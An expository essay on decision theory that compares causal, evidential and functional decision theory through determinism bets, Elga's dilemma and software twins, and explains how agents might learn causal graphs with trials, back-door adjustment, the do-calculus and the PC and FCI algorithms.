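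David Lewis answered in 1979 that the closest worlds where someone acts differently break our laws, but only slightly. *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft by Arif Ahmed (who devised Random Coin), illustrates this with Richard Nixon's washing machine. Nixon doesn't press the button. In the closest worlds where he does, everything matches our world until just before he presses it. Then a "small miracle" happens, perhaps a neuron firing that didn't fire in our world, and he presses the button. Our laws hold from then on, so his clothes are ready an hour later.

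This suits CDT well, because the predictor made her forecast long before the neuron fired, so the forecast stays the same. But it also implies that if you had done anything differently, our laws would have been false. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara repeats an example about a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. On Lewis's account, if somebody had put a glass of water on his lectern, he would have spent his career defending a false law.

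A rival account holds the laws fixed and changes the past. This also sounds odd, because it implies that if you had lowered your hand, the microscopic details of the universe would have been different all the way back, although history would have looked the same on any scale we notice.

### Betting on the past and betting on the laws

Ahmed turned these oddities into bets. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P, which concerns the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC. P is true if that state, together with our laws, determines that she will now lower her hand. She chooses her bet by raising or lowering it:

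| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie is certain of determinism. She therefore knows that if she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1, and that if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. But P is about the distant past, so under CDT she must give it the same probability *p* whichever act she supposes:

EU(raise) = 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

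EU(lower) = *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Under CDT, raising her hand is better by $9 at every value of *p*, so the theory recommends a bet she is certain to lose. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment compares this to betting that you aren't taking that very bet.

The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the distant past as the predictor, so a convinced two-boxer could simply accept the result. Ahmed replies in his draft that everyone he tried the case on, in seminars and pubs, preferred to lower their hand, including causal decision theorists. The case also needs no fantastic predictor, only an agent who believes in determinism, as plenty of sensible people do. Giving up determinism wouldn't remove the difficulty. In a similar case where the past is only an 80% reliable guide to the act, CDT still recommends, with suitable stakes, a bet that loses 20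 cents on average over one that gains 20 cents.

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz isn't persuaded and thinks the way Ahmed tells the story influences our judgement. Nobody can inspect the world of 10 million BC, so we picture Billy settling the bet by looking at Suzie's hand. In that case her winnings depend on what she does now, and CDT recommends lowering her hand. Schwarz thinks that when only the ancient past matters, raising it is the better choice, for the same reason that taking two boxes is better in Newcomb's problem.

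He does accept Ahmed's other case as a real challenge. You are almost certain that a deterministic theory, L, gives the true laws of nature, and you must bet for or against it:

| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on L | $1 | $0 |
| Bet against L | $0 | $1 |

Obviously you should bet on L. But suppose L is true and you bet on it, so you win. If you had bet against it instead, a small miracle would have happened, L would have been false, and you would have won that bet too. More generally, whenever you would win by betting on L, you would also win by betting against it. The probability that you would win by betting against L is therefore at least as high as the probability that you would win by betting on it. So CDT, combined with Lewis's miracles, permits you to bet against L, however strong your evidence for it. McNamara notes that it even requires you to bet against L if you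 have any credence that L is false whichever way you bet.

A two-boxer can't dismiss this as just another Newcomb problem, because no argument for two-boxing involves betting against a theory that one firmly believes and can't affect.

### Elga's dilemma

The obvious repair is to hold the laws fixed instead of the past, but Elga (2021) proved in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no repair of this general kind can give a causal decision theorist everything she wants.

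He uses two cases with the same acts. In both, D is a deterministic theory that you think is more likely true than not. In the first case, you endorse D by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down, and you care only about being right. In the second, you care about H, the proposition that D and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that you raise your hand. It is worth a million to you if H is true, and a thousand if you keep your hand down. The second case has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, where raising your hand corresponds to one-boxing. A causal decision theorist would like to raise her hand in the first case and keep it down in the second.

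Elga's result covers every theory that values an act by averaging over outcomes with the probabilities they have on the supposition that you perform it. The proof comes down to a chain of inequalities:

P(D if you raise) ≤ P(H if you raise) ≤ P(H if you don't) ≤ P(not D if you don't)

The step on the left holds because if you raise your hand and D is true, the past must have been of the kind that makes you raise it, so H is also true. The step on the right holds because if you don't raise it and H is true, D must be false. The middle step comes from two-boxing, which requires keeping your hand down to be better however small the thousand is compared with the million, so raising it must not make H more probable.

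But endorsing D is the better choice only if P(D if you raise) is *greater* than P(not D if you don't). No way of supposing acts can meet both conditions. The same chain shows why you can't keep both the past and the laws fixed. If H and D had the same probabilities whichever act you supposed, the chain would give P(D) ≤ 1 − P(D), so you couldn't be more than 50% confident in D.

EDT avoids this problem because it one-boxes. Elga lists ways a causal decision theorist could avoid it too, but each has its own difficulties, and he admits he wishes he didn't have to choose between them.

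### Fusco's absolution

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the proof uses the same probabilities in both cases. An agent who learns what the prizes are may change her mind about what she will do, as in Death in Damascus, and this changes her beliefs about anything that predicts her act. So even if she starts both cases with the same beliefs, they may differ by the time she acts.

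Fusco illustrates this with a woman who lives in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the woman would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that the woman would go. The woman starts out 75% confident that the predictor expected her to stay. Under CDT, staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. The more she leans towards staying, the more confident she becomes that the money is in Hoboken.

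In a second version of the problem, the predictor has put $20 in the woman's bank account if the forecast was "Hoboken", and there is $5 in Secaucus whatever the forecast was. Going to Secaucus is then better by $5, whatever probability she gives to each forecast. As she gets on the bus, she becomes confident that the $20 isn't in her account. She began both problems with the same beliefs, but CDT recommended different acts. Similarly, in Elga's cases, the agent comes to expect H when she decides to endorse D, and to expect that H is false when she decides to take the thousand.

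Fusco is right that this blocks the proof, but it doesn't yet yield the two choices. If the agent holds the past fixed, as Lewis does, then P(H if you raise) equals P(H if you don't) whatever her beliefs are by then. The rest of the chain follows, and endorsing D is never better than denying it. If she holds the laws fixed and is confident of D, raising her hand makes H very probable, and she gives up the thousand for it. To get both choices, she has to hold the laws fixed in one case and the past in the other. Fusco declines to settle whether the laws or the past would have been different, and argues that the practical question doesn't depend on it, but it seems to in Elga's pair of cases.

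### Other ways out

McNamara's reason for switching is that what we hold fixed when we suppose something depends on the conversation. In one conversation it can be right to say that Caesar would have used nuclear weapons if he had fought in Korea, and in another that he would have used catapults. McNamara proposes that we hold fixed the answer to whichever question is salient. Someone betting on L has made it salient whether L is a law, so she should suppose that L stays true (if it is true) whichever way she bets. McNamara aims for a version of CDT that still takes two boxes but wins both of Ahmed's bets. Elga had considered this sort of approach and warned that it isn't obvious how the decision determines what to hold fixed, especially in cases that combine the two bets.

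Kment shows that holding the laws fixed everywhere isn't enough. He rewrites Suzie's bet so that the proposition is about whether the laws, combined with the past state of the *actual* world, require her to lower her hand. Whether that proposition is true depends only on the laws, so an agent who holds them fixed raises her hand and loses. As a compromise, he proposes assessing acts by EDT on the assumption that facts outside your influence determine your act, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't, then averaging the two assessments, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. He accepts that this disagrees with CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem.

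Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, try to keep two-boxing by leaving irrelevant conditionals out of the calculation, such as those that combine an act with circumstances in which the laws rule it out. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that two-boxing follows from their theory in every case. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, looks for an account on which a different choice would not have required a broken law or a different beginning of the universe. Schwarz is tempted to say that neither of Ahmed's cases has a right choice, because the suppositions CDT needs are undefined there.

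In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) defend CDT by adding impossible worlds to it. (This is Timothy Luke Williamson, not the Timothy Williamson who defends the standard account of counterpossibles.) In the closest world where you bet against L, the past is the same, L is still true, and the two together determine that you bet on L, but you bet against it anyway. To stop contradictions from spreading, they count a world as less similar to ours the more impossibilities it contains, so the closest world has only the one needed to change your act. You lose the bet in that world, which is the right result because L is true.

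If CDT needed this reply, it would lose its advantage over FDT, since both would depend on a theory of impossible worlds. But Williamson and Sandgren also offer a version without impossible worlds. In that version, you take the bet to be about whether the *actual* world obeys L, so a small miracle in some other possible world doesn't affect who wins. This helps with betting on the laws, though Kment's example suggests that referring to the actual world can create new problems in other cases.

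### Three things "impossible" can mean

When Carl supposes that a perfect predictor got it wrong, he contradicts what he knows, but a predictor who is never wrong could still have been wrong, just as a person who caught every train could have missed one. When Lewis supposes that an extra neuron fired, he contradicts our laws of nature, but a world with slightly different laws could consistently include that firing. When an agent who follows FDT supposes a different output, it contradicts logic, so no consistent world fits the supposition.

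Stalnaker's and Lewis's account of conditionals works for Carl's supposition and for the neuron because both cases have possible worlds to compare, which an agent can use to calculate definite probabilities. Ahmed's bets show that philosophers disagree about which worlds are closest, and that the usual choice can lead to terrible advice. But they are still disagreeing about explicit rules, and FDT can't use those rules for an output that is logically impossible.

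Determinism is a problem for FDT too, because an agent's brain or computer can't physically produce a different output unless the past was different or a law fails. So to apply FDT to Ahmed's bets, a functional decision theorist has to decide what to suppose about the past and the laws, as well as about mathematics.

### An agent that knows its own program

CDT's position is hardest to defend when the agent is a program that knows its own code and inputs. *Can you control the past?* describes a prisoner's dilemma between deterministic software twins that receive the same inputs. If their code returns "defect" on these inputs, that is a mathematical truth. A twin that knows the code and is certain that it is running it correctly on these inputs can't consistently suppose that it cooperates.

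The program could give up the certainty that it is running correctly, since it runs on a physical machine and a stray particle can flip a bit. Supposing that the machine cooperates is then like supposing that Nixon's neuron fires, because it changes a physical event and leaves arithmetic as it is.

But a program shouldn't judge an option by what would follow from a malfunction. In the cosmic ray case, an agent that supposed a real ray had made it take the $100 would expect a hospital bill and be afraid to take the money. Treating the act as an intervention solves this, because it cuts the act's dependence on the code and on any rays. The probability of a ray remains tiny, so a hospital bill is very unlikely. The code's output is also unchanged, but this creates no contradiction because the altered model doesn't require the act to match the output. The same method works for the program that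 reasoned its way out of taking the $10, since setting its act to "take the $10" yields $10 even if it has already proved that it will take the $5.

Intervening is therefore a way to calculate, but FDT can also use it, by setting the output of the code instead of the act, provided somebody supplies the graph. The forum post *Decision theory* presents Pearl's networks as a general way to work out what would happen if we took actions that we won't take, but gives three plausible ways to set up an agent that uses them. One is Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, FDT's forerunner.

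With the software twins, whether CDT relies on an impossible supposition depends on which variable the agent sets. Under CDT, each twin evaluates cooperating on the supposition that the other, running the same code on the same input, still defects. Two machines could differ in this way if one malfunctioned, but the code itself returns only one answer. CDT therefore avoids logically impossible suppositions only if the agent's act is a physical event that could differ from its program's output. If the act is defined as whatever the code returns, as in a purely mathematical model of an agent, no malfunction is possible, and supposing a different act contradicts logic under CDT just as it does under FDT.

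## How can an agent find the causal graph it needs?

To apply CDT, an agent needs the probability of each outcome under an intervention on its act, given what it has observed. It can calculate these probabilities from a causal graph, but somebody has to find the graph first. EDT needs less because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, an agent following it can watch similar agents face the same decision, record their acts and results, and use the frequencies. An agent following CDT can't rely on those frequencies, because the agents who chose one act may have differed from the others in some way that also affected their results.

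### Running a trial

The most direct solution is a randomised trial. You find agents who are similar enough to you and face the same decision, assign each of them an act at random, and record what they observed and how they fared.

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, explains why this works with a medical example. Suppose people who take a certain substance get a certain disease less often. Maybe the substance protects them, or maybe people who take it care more about their health and so exercise more, and the exercise protects them. In a trial, the experimenters pay some people to take the substance and give the others a placebo. Taking it is then no longer a sign that someone cares about their health, so if exercise was the whole explanation, the correlation should disappear.

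MacDermott and colleagues add that in problems like Newcomb's, the experimenter has to assign acts from outside the system, so that the predictor couldn't have foreseen the assignments. Suppose the predictor bases her forecasts on the participants' characters and fills the opaque box for 60% of them. If the experimenter then assigns each participant's act by tossing a coin, about 60% of each group will find the million, and the two-boxers will average $1,000 more. But if the predictor can foresee the coin tosses with 99% accuracy, the one-boxers will average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. The assignments would then be linked to her forecasts as well as to the acts, so comparing the groups wouldn't isolate what the acts cause.

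### Adjusting for a common cause

Trials are often too slow, expensive or dangerous, but an agent can sometimes use ordinary records to work out what a trial would have found. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill and half mildly ill. A drug is taken by 80% of the severely ill patients but only 20% of the mildly ill ones.

| | Took the drug | Of whom recovered | Didn't take it | Of whom recovered |
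|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points among both severe and mild patients. It looks harmful in the bottom row, where the people who took it recovered less often overall, because most of them were severely ill to begin with.

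To find the drug's effect, you weight the recovery rates by how common each kind of patient is in the whole population:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%

The drug's raw recovery rate of 50% is an average of the same rates with the wrong weights, 80% severe and 20% mild, the proportions among people who took the drug.

This follows from what an intervention is. In the graph for this example, severity has arrows to the drug and to recovery, and the drug has an arrow to recovery. The probability of any combination of the three is therefore

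P(severity) × P(drug | severity) × P(recovery | drug, severity)

Intervening on the drug removes the middle factor, because severity no longer influences who takes it. The other two factors stay the same, and summing over severe and mild patients gives the 65%.

Pearl's *back-door criterion* specifies which variables an agent can adjust for in this way. A back-door path is a route through the graph from the act to the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the act, such as drug ← severity → recovery. The agent needs a set of variables that blocks every such path and contains nothing downstream of the act. Holding fixed a common cause or an intermediate step on a path blocks that path.

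Adjusting for everything you have measured can be a mistake. If the drug works by reducing fever, comparing only patients with the same fever would hide the benefit. Holding fixed a common effect of two variables can also create a correlation between them where there was none. In an example from Stern's *The Chances of Choices*, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies have better prospects if their mothers smoked, because otherwise the low weight is more likely to come from a dangerous genetic condition. Smoking does nothing to remove the condition. It looks beneficial only because both smoking and the condition reduce birth weight, so among underweight babies, the presence of one makes the other less likely. CDT's formula is reliable only if the agent's observations aren't effects of the act it is choosing.

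### When nobody recorded the common cause

If the hospital kept no record of severity, you can sometimes still find the drug's effect with Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain a "do". If the graph meets certain conditions, the rules let you ignore an observation, replace an intervention with an observation, or ignore an intervention. If you can remove every "do", you can calculate the effect from records alone. Mathematicians proved in 2006 that the rules are complete, so if the rules can't remove every "do", no other method can find the effect without assumptions beyond those in the graph.

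For example, suppose the drug works only by raising the level of an antibody, and severity affects that level only by influencing who takes the drug. You can then read the drug's effect on the antibody straight from the records. To find the antibody's effect on recovery, you compare patients who made the same choice about the drug, which blocks the path through severity. Putting the two together gives

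P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σₘ P(m | drug) × Σ_d P(recovery | m, d) × P(d)

where *m* is the antibody level and *d* is whether the patient took the drug. Nothing on the right-hand side mentions severity. But if the drug also helped patients in some other way, this calculation would fail, and no quantity of such records would settle how well the drug works.

### Learning the arrows from data

Adjustment and the do-calculus both start from a graph, so the agent still has to find out where the arrows go. Research on this problem is called causal discovery. It relies on the causal Markov condition, which Stern (2016) sets out in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*. Under this condition, once you know a variable's direct causes, learning about anything that isn't downstream of the variable tells you nothing more about it. The arrows in a graph therefore imply that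 certain variables will be statistically independent, which an agent can check in data.

Two independent causes become dependent once an agent takes their common effect into account, and this pattern is distinctive of common effects. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* gives the example of Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers. Normally, she can learn nothing about the dinner from whether the lunch was contaminated. But if she gets food poisoning and then learns that the lunch was fine, she should suspect the dinner.

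Chains and common causes can't be distinguished like this. Suppose smokers get a disease more often, and both smoking and the disease are correlated with some substance in the blood. Among people with the same level of the substance, smokers and non-smokers get the disease equally often. Perhaps smoking produces the substance, which causes the disease (a chain). Or perhaps people have different levels of it from birth, and it causes both the disease and a taste for smoking (a common cause). With *s* for smoking, *m* for the substance and *c* for the disease, the two graphs give the probability of any combination as

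P(*s*) × P(*m* | *s*) × P(*c* | *m*)

P(*m*) × P(*s* | *m*) × P(*c* | *m*)

These are equal, because the first two factors in each multiply to the joint probability of *s* and *m*. The two graphs therefore fit the data equally well, however much you collect. Yet CDT's advice depends on which graph is correct. Giving up smoking protects you if the graph is a chain, but not if the substance is a common cause. To tell which is correct, you would need a trial or some other information, such as blood samples taken before people started smoking.

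### PC and FCI

The best-known method for learning a graph from independence tests is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *CauTion* (2026) describes it as having two phases, first finding which variables are directly connected, then finding the direction of as many connections as it can.

Adding a fourth variable to Fiona's case, whether she misses work, shows how the program works. The program first draws a line between every pair of variables, six in all. It then tests each pair for independence, at first with nothing held fixed, then holding fixed one neighbouring variable, then two, and so on. When it finds two variables independent, it deletes the line between them and records what it was holding fixed. Lunch and dinner are independent with nothing held fixed, so the program deletes their line. Lunch and missing work are independent once the program holds food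 poisoning fixed, and so are dinner and missing work, so it deletes those lines too. Three lines remain, joining food poisoning to each of the other variables.

Next, the program looks for common effects. Lunch and dinner are both connected to food poisoning but not to each other, and the program found them independent without holding food poisoning fixed. So food poisoning must be their common effect, and arrows run into it from both. The last arrow must run from food poisoning to missing work. If it ran the other way, missing work and lunch would both cause food poisoning, and the program would have found them independent without holding food poisoning fixed. Here PC recovers every arrow. When several directions fit the data equally well, as with the substance in the blood, PC leaves the line without an arrowhead.

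PC's conclusions depend on several assumptions besides the causal Markov condition. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists three of them: no common cause is missing from the data, the graph has no loops, and the data are *faithful* to the graph, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph implies it.

The drug example shows how faithfulness can fail. If the recovery rates stay the same but 60% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones take the drug, recovery is exactly 60% both among those who take it and among those who don't. The drug still raises everyone's chance of recovery by ten points, but the people who take it are more often severely ill, which exactly offsets the benefit. PC would find the drug and recovery independent and delete the line between them. An exact balance would be a coincidence, but in a small sample a rough balance can have the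 same result.

The FCI algorithm drops the assumption that the data include every common cause. It starts like PC, by deleting lines and finding common effects. Hidden causes can leave lines that PC's tests wouldn't remove, so FCI uses its provisional arrowheads to choose further sets of variables to hold fixed, tests the remaining lines again, and then works out the directions again. FCI marks each end of a line separately. An arrowhead means the variable at that end doesn't cause the other, a plain tail means it does, and a circle means the data don't determine whether it does. A line with arrowheads at both ends indicates a hidden common cause.

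In Fiona's case, FCI would put an arrowhead at the food-poisoning end of the line from lunch and a circle at the lunch end. These marks mean that being ill didn't contaminate her lunch, but the lunch might have made her ill, or something hidden might have caused both. FCI would still find that food poisoning makes her miss work. It gives the agent fewer answers than PC, but they are safer because it allows for hidden causes. FCI needs the Markov condition, faithfulness and correct test results, according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), and it takes much more computation than PC.

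### How well these methods work

Recent evaluations suggest that methods for inferring a causal graph from data still make many errors. These evaluations often use the F1 score, which combines the share of true arrows that a method finds with the share of its reported arrows that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Across 14 datasets in *FoundCause* (2026), PC averaged 0.449. GES and GRaSP, which search for a well-fitting graph, did slightly better, averaging 0.505 and 0.516 respectively.

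GRaSP found all 46 connections in a model resembling ALARM, a standard test network based on hospital monitoring, but only 20 of 39 in data from a physical apparatus built to test causal discovery methods.

More data doesn't necessarily fix this. When *CasualSynth* (2026) ran PC on ALARM itself, increasing the sample size from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced the total number of false and missing connections only from 12 to 9. The remaining errors were still in the same parts of the network, partly because some variables had more direct causes than the program was allowed to hold fixed at once.

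It is also hard to know in advance which method to trust. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 1,200 artificial systems and some real datasets, and no method was best on all of them. Some of the newer methods are neural networks trained on large collections of artificial graphs, and their scores may partly depend on how closely the test resembles their training data. A method can also do badly when its assumptions are met, as one designed for linear relationships did on larger linear problems in *CausalProfiler* (2025).

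*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a real decision-maker's situation. The researchers followed 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters, recording 71 types of corporate action and 11 accounting items. Annotators who hadn't seen the data judged which actions directly affect which items. The researchers then measured how often each method ranked a real effect of an action above a spurious one, where guessing would score 0.5. The causal discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700, while simply correlating each action with later changes in the accounts scored 0.824.

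That comparison overstates how well simple correlation does, because some items respond to most actions and a method can do well just by favouring them. When the researchers corrected for this by comparing different actions' effects on the same item, correlation scored 0.643 and the best discovery method 0.579. The annotators could also be wrong, since they were unanimous on only 95 of the 222 effects they classed as direct. Still, the study identifies obstacles that a better algorithm wouldn't remove. For 40 of the 71 actions, there were too few cases to detect a small effect reliably. Companies also tended to do several things at once, and if two actions always occur together, nobody can separate their effects.

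These evaluations cover more of the causal graph than an agent usually needs, which limits their relevance to CDT. An agent choosing an act needs to know what that act affects, but it doesn't need most of the other arrows. It often knows the order of events, which rules out arrows from later events to earlier ones, and it can experiment if it faces similar choices repeatedly. But when an agent can't experiment and suspects a hidden common cause, it may have no reliable way to find even the few arrows it needs.

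### Is your own act an intervention?

In a trial, somebody else assigns the acts, but when you deliberate, your act comes from your own character and beliefs, which a predictor may have studied. So it isn't obvious that you should evaluate your own choice as if somebody else had assigned it.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that CDT and EDT can use the same formula, and that much of the dispute between them is about whether a choice is an intervention. They distinguish learning that an event occurs from learning that someone has acted to bring it about. In the smoking lesion case, this means adding a variable for your intervention, with an arrow to smoking and no arrows into it. Smoking is then a common effect of the lesion and the intervention. By the causal Markov condition, those two causes are independent as long as you don't yet know whether you will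 smoke. Intervening to smoke is therefore no evidence that you have the lesion, so even EDT's formula recommends smoking.

Pearl thinks that agents should always regard their choices as interventions. Christopher Hitchcock, who developed Glymour and Meek's proposal in 2016, also defends the more modest idea that people discussing a decision problem should use causal models to make explicit their causal assumptions and the question they are asking. Stern endorses this idea.

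In his 2016 dissertation, Stern argues that whether you are intervening depends on the situation. Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but if she dyes her skin, she has no reason to expect fatigue, because her decision has nothing to do with her iron levels. In Newcomb's problem, however, you may be unable to intervene. If the predictor would be right in every possible case, nothing could change your act without also changing her forecast. The same may be true of a predictor with 95% accuracy, for example if she errs only when the air pressure fluctuates, which you can't control. Stern recommends one-boxing in these cases.

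If you aren't sure whether you are intervening, you could average the two ways of evaluating your options, weighted by your confidence in each. With a 95% accurate predictor, two-boxing gains you $1,000 if you are intervening and costs you $899,000 in expectation if you aren't, so it is better only if you are more than about 99.9% (899/900) confident that you are intervening.

Stern thinks this average is too crude, since a decision can share a cause with some of an act's correlates but not with others. Suppose an obsession with Halloween gives children yellowish skin and also gets them ostracised. Moriah's decision to dye her skin might come from such an obsession, so she should take the correlation between yellowish skin and being ostracised into account, while still ignoring the one between yellowish skin and fatigue. Stern therefore has her evaluate her *intention* to dye her skin, using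 graphs that show what might have caused that intention.

A causal decision theorist won't welcome these conclusions, because Stern's theory sometimes recommends one-boxing. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes a possible reply, which is that only interventions are genuine choices and standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. This preserves the recommendation to two-box, but it requires you to choose as though you are intervening even if you are confident that you aren't.

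Schwarz thinks causal decision theorists shouldn't rely on interventions at all. A robot whose program fully determines what it does still has decisions to make, though nothing outside the program can set its choice. A random electromagnetic fluctuation in your muscles technically counts as an intervention if it makes you take one box. But evaluating one-boxing by supposing such a fluctuation would be as odd as evaluating the choice to take the $100 by supposing that a cosmic ray has struck.

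### Doing without a single graph

Lewis's and Skyrms's versions of CDT avoid this problem because they are defined without interventions. They average over states that the agent can't influence, which Lewis calls *dependency hypotheses*. Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. Newcomb's problem has two: the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, or it is empty whatever the agent does. Two-boxing is better under both, so the agent can apply CDT and two-box without a causal graph and without deciding whether its choice is an intervention.

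Joyce objects that nobody can hold a complete dependency hypothesis in mind. Stern therefore suggests using causal models instead. An agent can leave out whatever is irrelevant to its decision, as long as it includes the common causes of the variables that remain. It can also give some probability to each of several models. Levinstein and Soares write CDT's general formula in this form:

EU(a) = Σᵢ P(Gᵢ) × Σₛ P(s | doᵢ(ACT = a)) × U(a, s)

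Here Gᵢ is one of the graphs the agent considers possible, doᵢ is an intervention in that graph, and s is a state of the world. The agent can drop the "do" only if its hypotheses are detailed enough. In the lesion case, for instance, it would need separate hypotheses for having the lesion and not having it.

The agent has to use its probabilities for the graphs as they stand, without treating its own act as evidence about which is correct. The same goes for competing views about the probabilities within a graph, and Schwarz gives an example. Suppose you are evenly divided between two views. On one, you have a 90% chance of deciding to smoke and a 90% chance of staying healthy. On the other, both chances are 10%. Neither view says that your decision affects your health. But if you take deciding to smoke as evidence, the first view becomes 90% likely, and your probability of staying healthy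 rises from 50% to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

You would then be smoking for the sake of good news, which CDT is supposed to prevent. Averaging with your original probabilities avoids this.

An agent can therefore follow CDT even when the data don't settle which graph is right, but CDT's advice may be sensitive to small doubts. In the smoking lesion case, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose there is a probability *q* that no lesion is involved and that smoking itself raises the risk of cancer from 1% to 99%. The expected cost of smoking is then *q* × $980,000, so CDT recommends smoking only if *q* is below about 0.1%. An agent who had learned about the lesion from correlations alone could hardly be that confident in it, so CDT would recommend not smoking.

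## How can an agent find out what depends on its algorithm?

To apply CDT, an agent needs a graph of what its act causes. To apply FDT, it also needs to know what depends on the output of its decision function, such as a forecast that somebody made by modelling the agent. Causal discovery methods make many mistakes, but nobody has any method for finding the extra dependencies that FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they don't know whether Pearl's framework can represent such dependence satisfactorily.

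Randomized trials can reveal the causal dependence that CDT uses, but not the dependence on an algorithm's output that FDT uses. An experimenter can assign acts at random, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that she could also assign whole decision rules at random. But she can't assign what a function returns. Suppose two machines in separate rooms run the same code and she rewrites it on one of them. That machine now runs a different function, and the other is unaffected. She would find no dependence between the machines, although FDT's argument for cooperating with a twin requires it.

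A trial would be more useful if FDT replaced its impossible suppositions with the possible one that Kocurek favours, in which the agent imagines having run a different function all along. An experimenter could give many programs different decision rules, let the predictor study them, and see whether her forecasts change. But this would make the graph easier to find only by changing FDT's advice, since on the new supposition you should defect against an alien who arrived at your algorithm independently.

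### Two problems with the same data

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion show how much an agent could know and still lack FDT's graph. Gibbard and Harper's relabelling turns one problem into the other, and Yudkowsky and Soares carry it out variable by variable:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Predisposed to take one box, or both | No lesion, or lesion |
| Predictor right or wrong this time | Luck, good or bad |
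| Forecast | Cancer or no cancer |
| Opaque box full or empty | Alive or dead |
| Take one box, or both | Refrain, or smoke |

As set up here, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion have the same probabilities and the same causal arrows, so neither unlimited records nor a randomised trial could distinguish them. If an experimenter made people take both boxes, the share of full boxes would stay the same, as would the share of people with cancer if she made them smoke. Yet FDT needs an arrow from the agent's function to the forecast and must not have one from the function to the cancer. A CDT agent who can't tell a chain from a common cause can use a trial to distinguish them, but an FDT agent could have the complete causal graph of these variables and still not know what to do.

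The table leaves out a variable on which the two problems differ, the output of the decision function. If you learned what your function returns, you would learn a lot about the forecast. But if a person craves cigarettes, you would learn nothing more about whether they have the lesion from what their function returns. This is presumably why Levinstein and Soares remark in a note that an agent can partly read off these dependencies from its conditional probabilities. But the agent needs a source for those probabilities, and records of other people's choices and forecasts don't include what a function returns. To connect the forecast with its function, the agent must already have reason to think that the predictor works out what the function will do.

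### Psychopath Button

In most standard cases, FDT's graph is easy to draw from the story. Andy Egan's Psychopath Button (2007) is an exception. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without them, but you are quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and you would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die.

CDT treats whether you are a psychopath as already settled. The more you expect to press the button, the more you suspect that you are a psychopath, and the less attractive pressing becomes. If you deliberate to equilibrium, you end up confident that you won't press it, though you may still choose at random, with a small chance of pressing.

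Levinstein and Soares prefer a graph for FDT with an arrow from your decision function to your being a psychopath. They reason that psychopaths just are people who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances, and your decision function determines how you would act. If it returned "press", you would be a psychopath and would die, so FDT recommends not pressing the button.

In a note, they mention another way to model the case. Perhaps psychopathy isn't part of the reasoning you use to decide, but bypasses it and partly controls your acts directly. In that case the output of your function has no effect on whether you are a psychopath, and FDT uses the probability you started with. Suppose that 1% of people are psychopaths, that a world without them is worth 10 to you, and that dying is worth −90. Whenever your reasoning is in control, the output "press" is worth

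0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9

and FDT recommends pressing. So the advice depends on what psychopathy is, and the story doesn't settle that. Someone who follows CDT can leave the question open, because on either view her act doesn't cause her to be a psychopath.

### Murder Lesion

James Joyce discussed a similar case, Murder Lesion, in 2012. You are aiming a gun at Alfred, a despot. Killing him would improve life in your country, but if you shoot and miss, he will make it much worse. You have no moral qualms. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve and makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Killing Alfred is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. You don't know whether you have the lesion.

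In CDT's graph, the lesion has arrows to the act and to the shaking hands, and the act and the shaking determine the payoff. If you begin 20% confident that you have the lesion, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so it looks better than holding fire. But leaning towards shooting is evidence that you have the lesion. Deliberation settles when you are 25% confident that you have it, because shooting is then worth 0.

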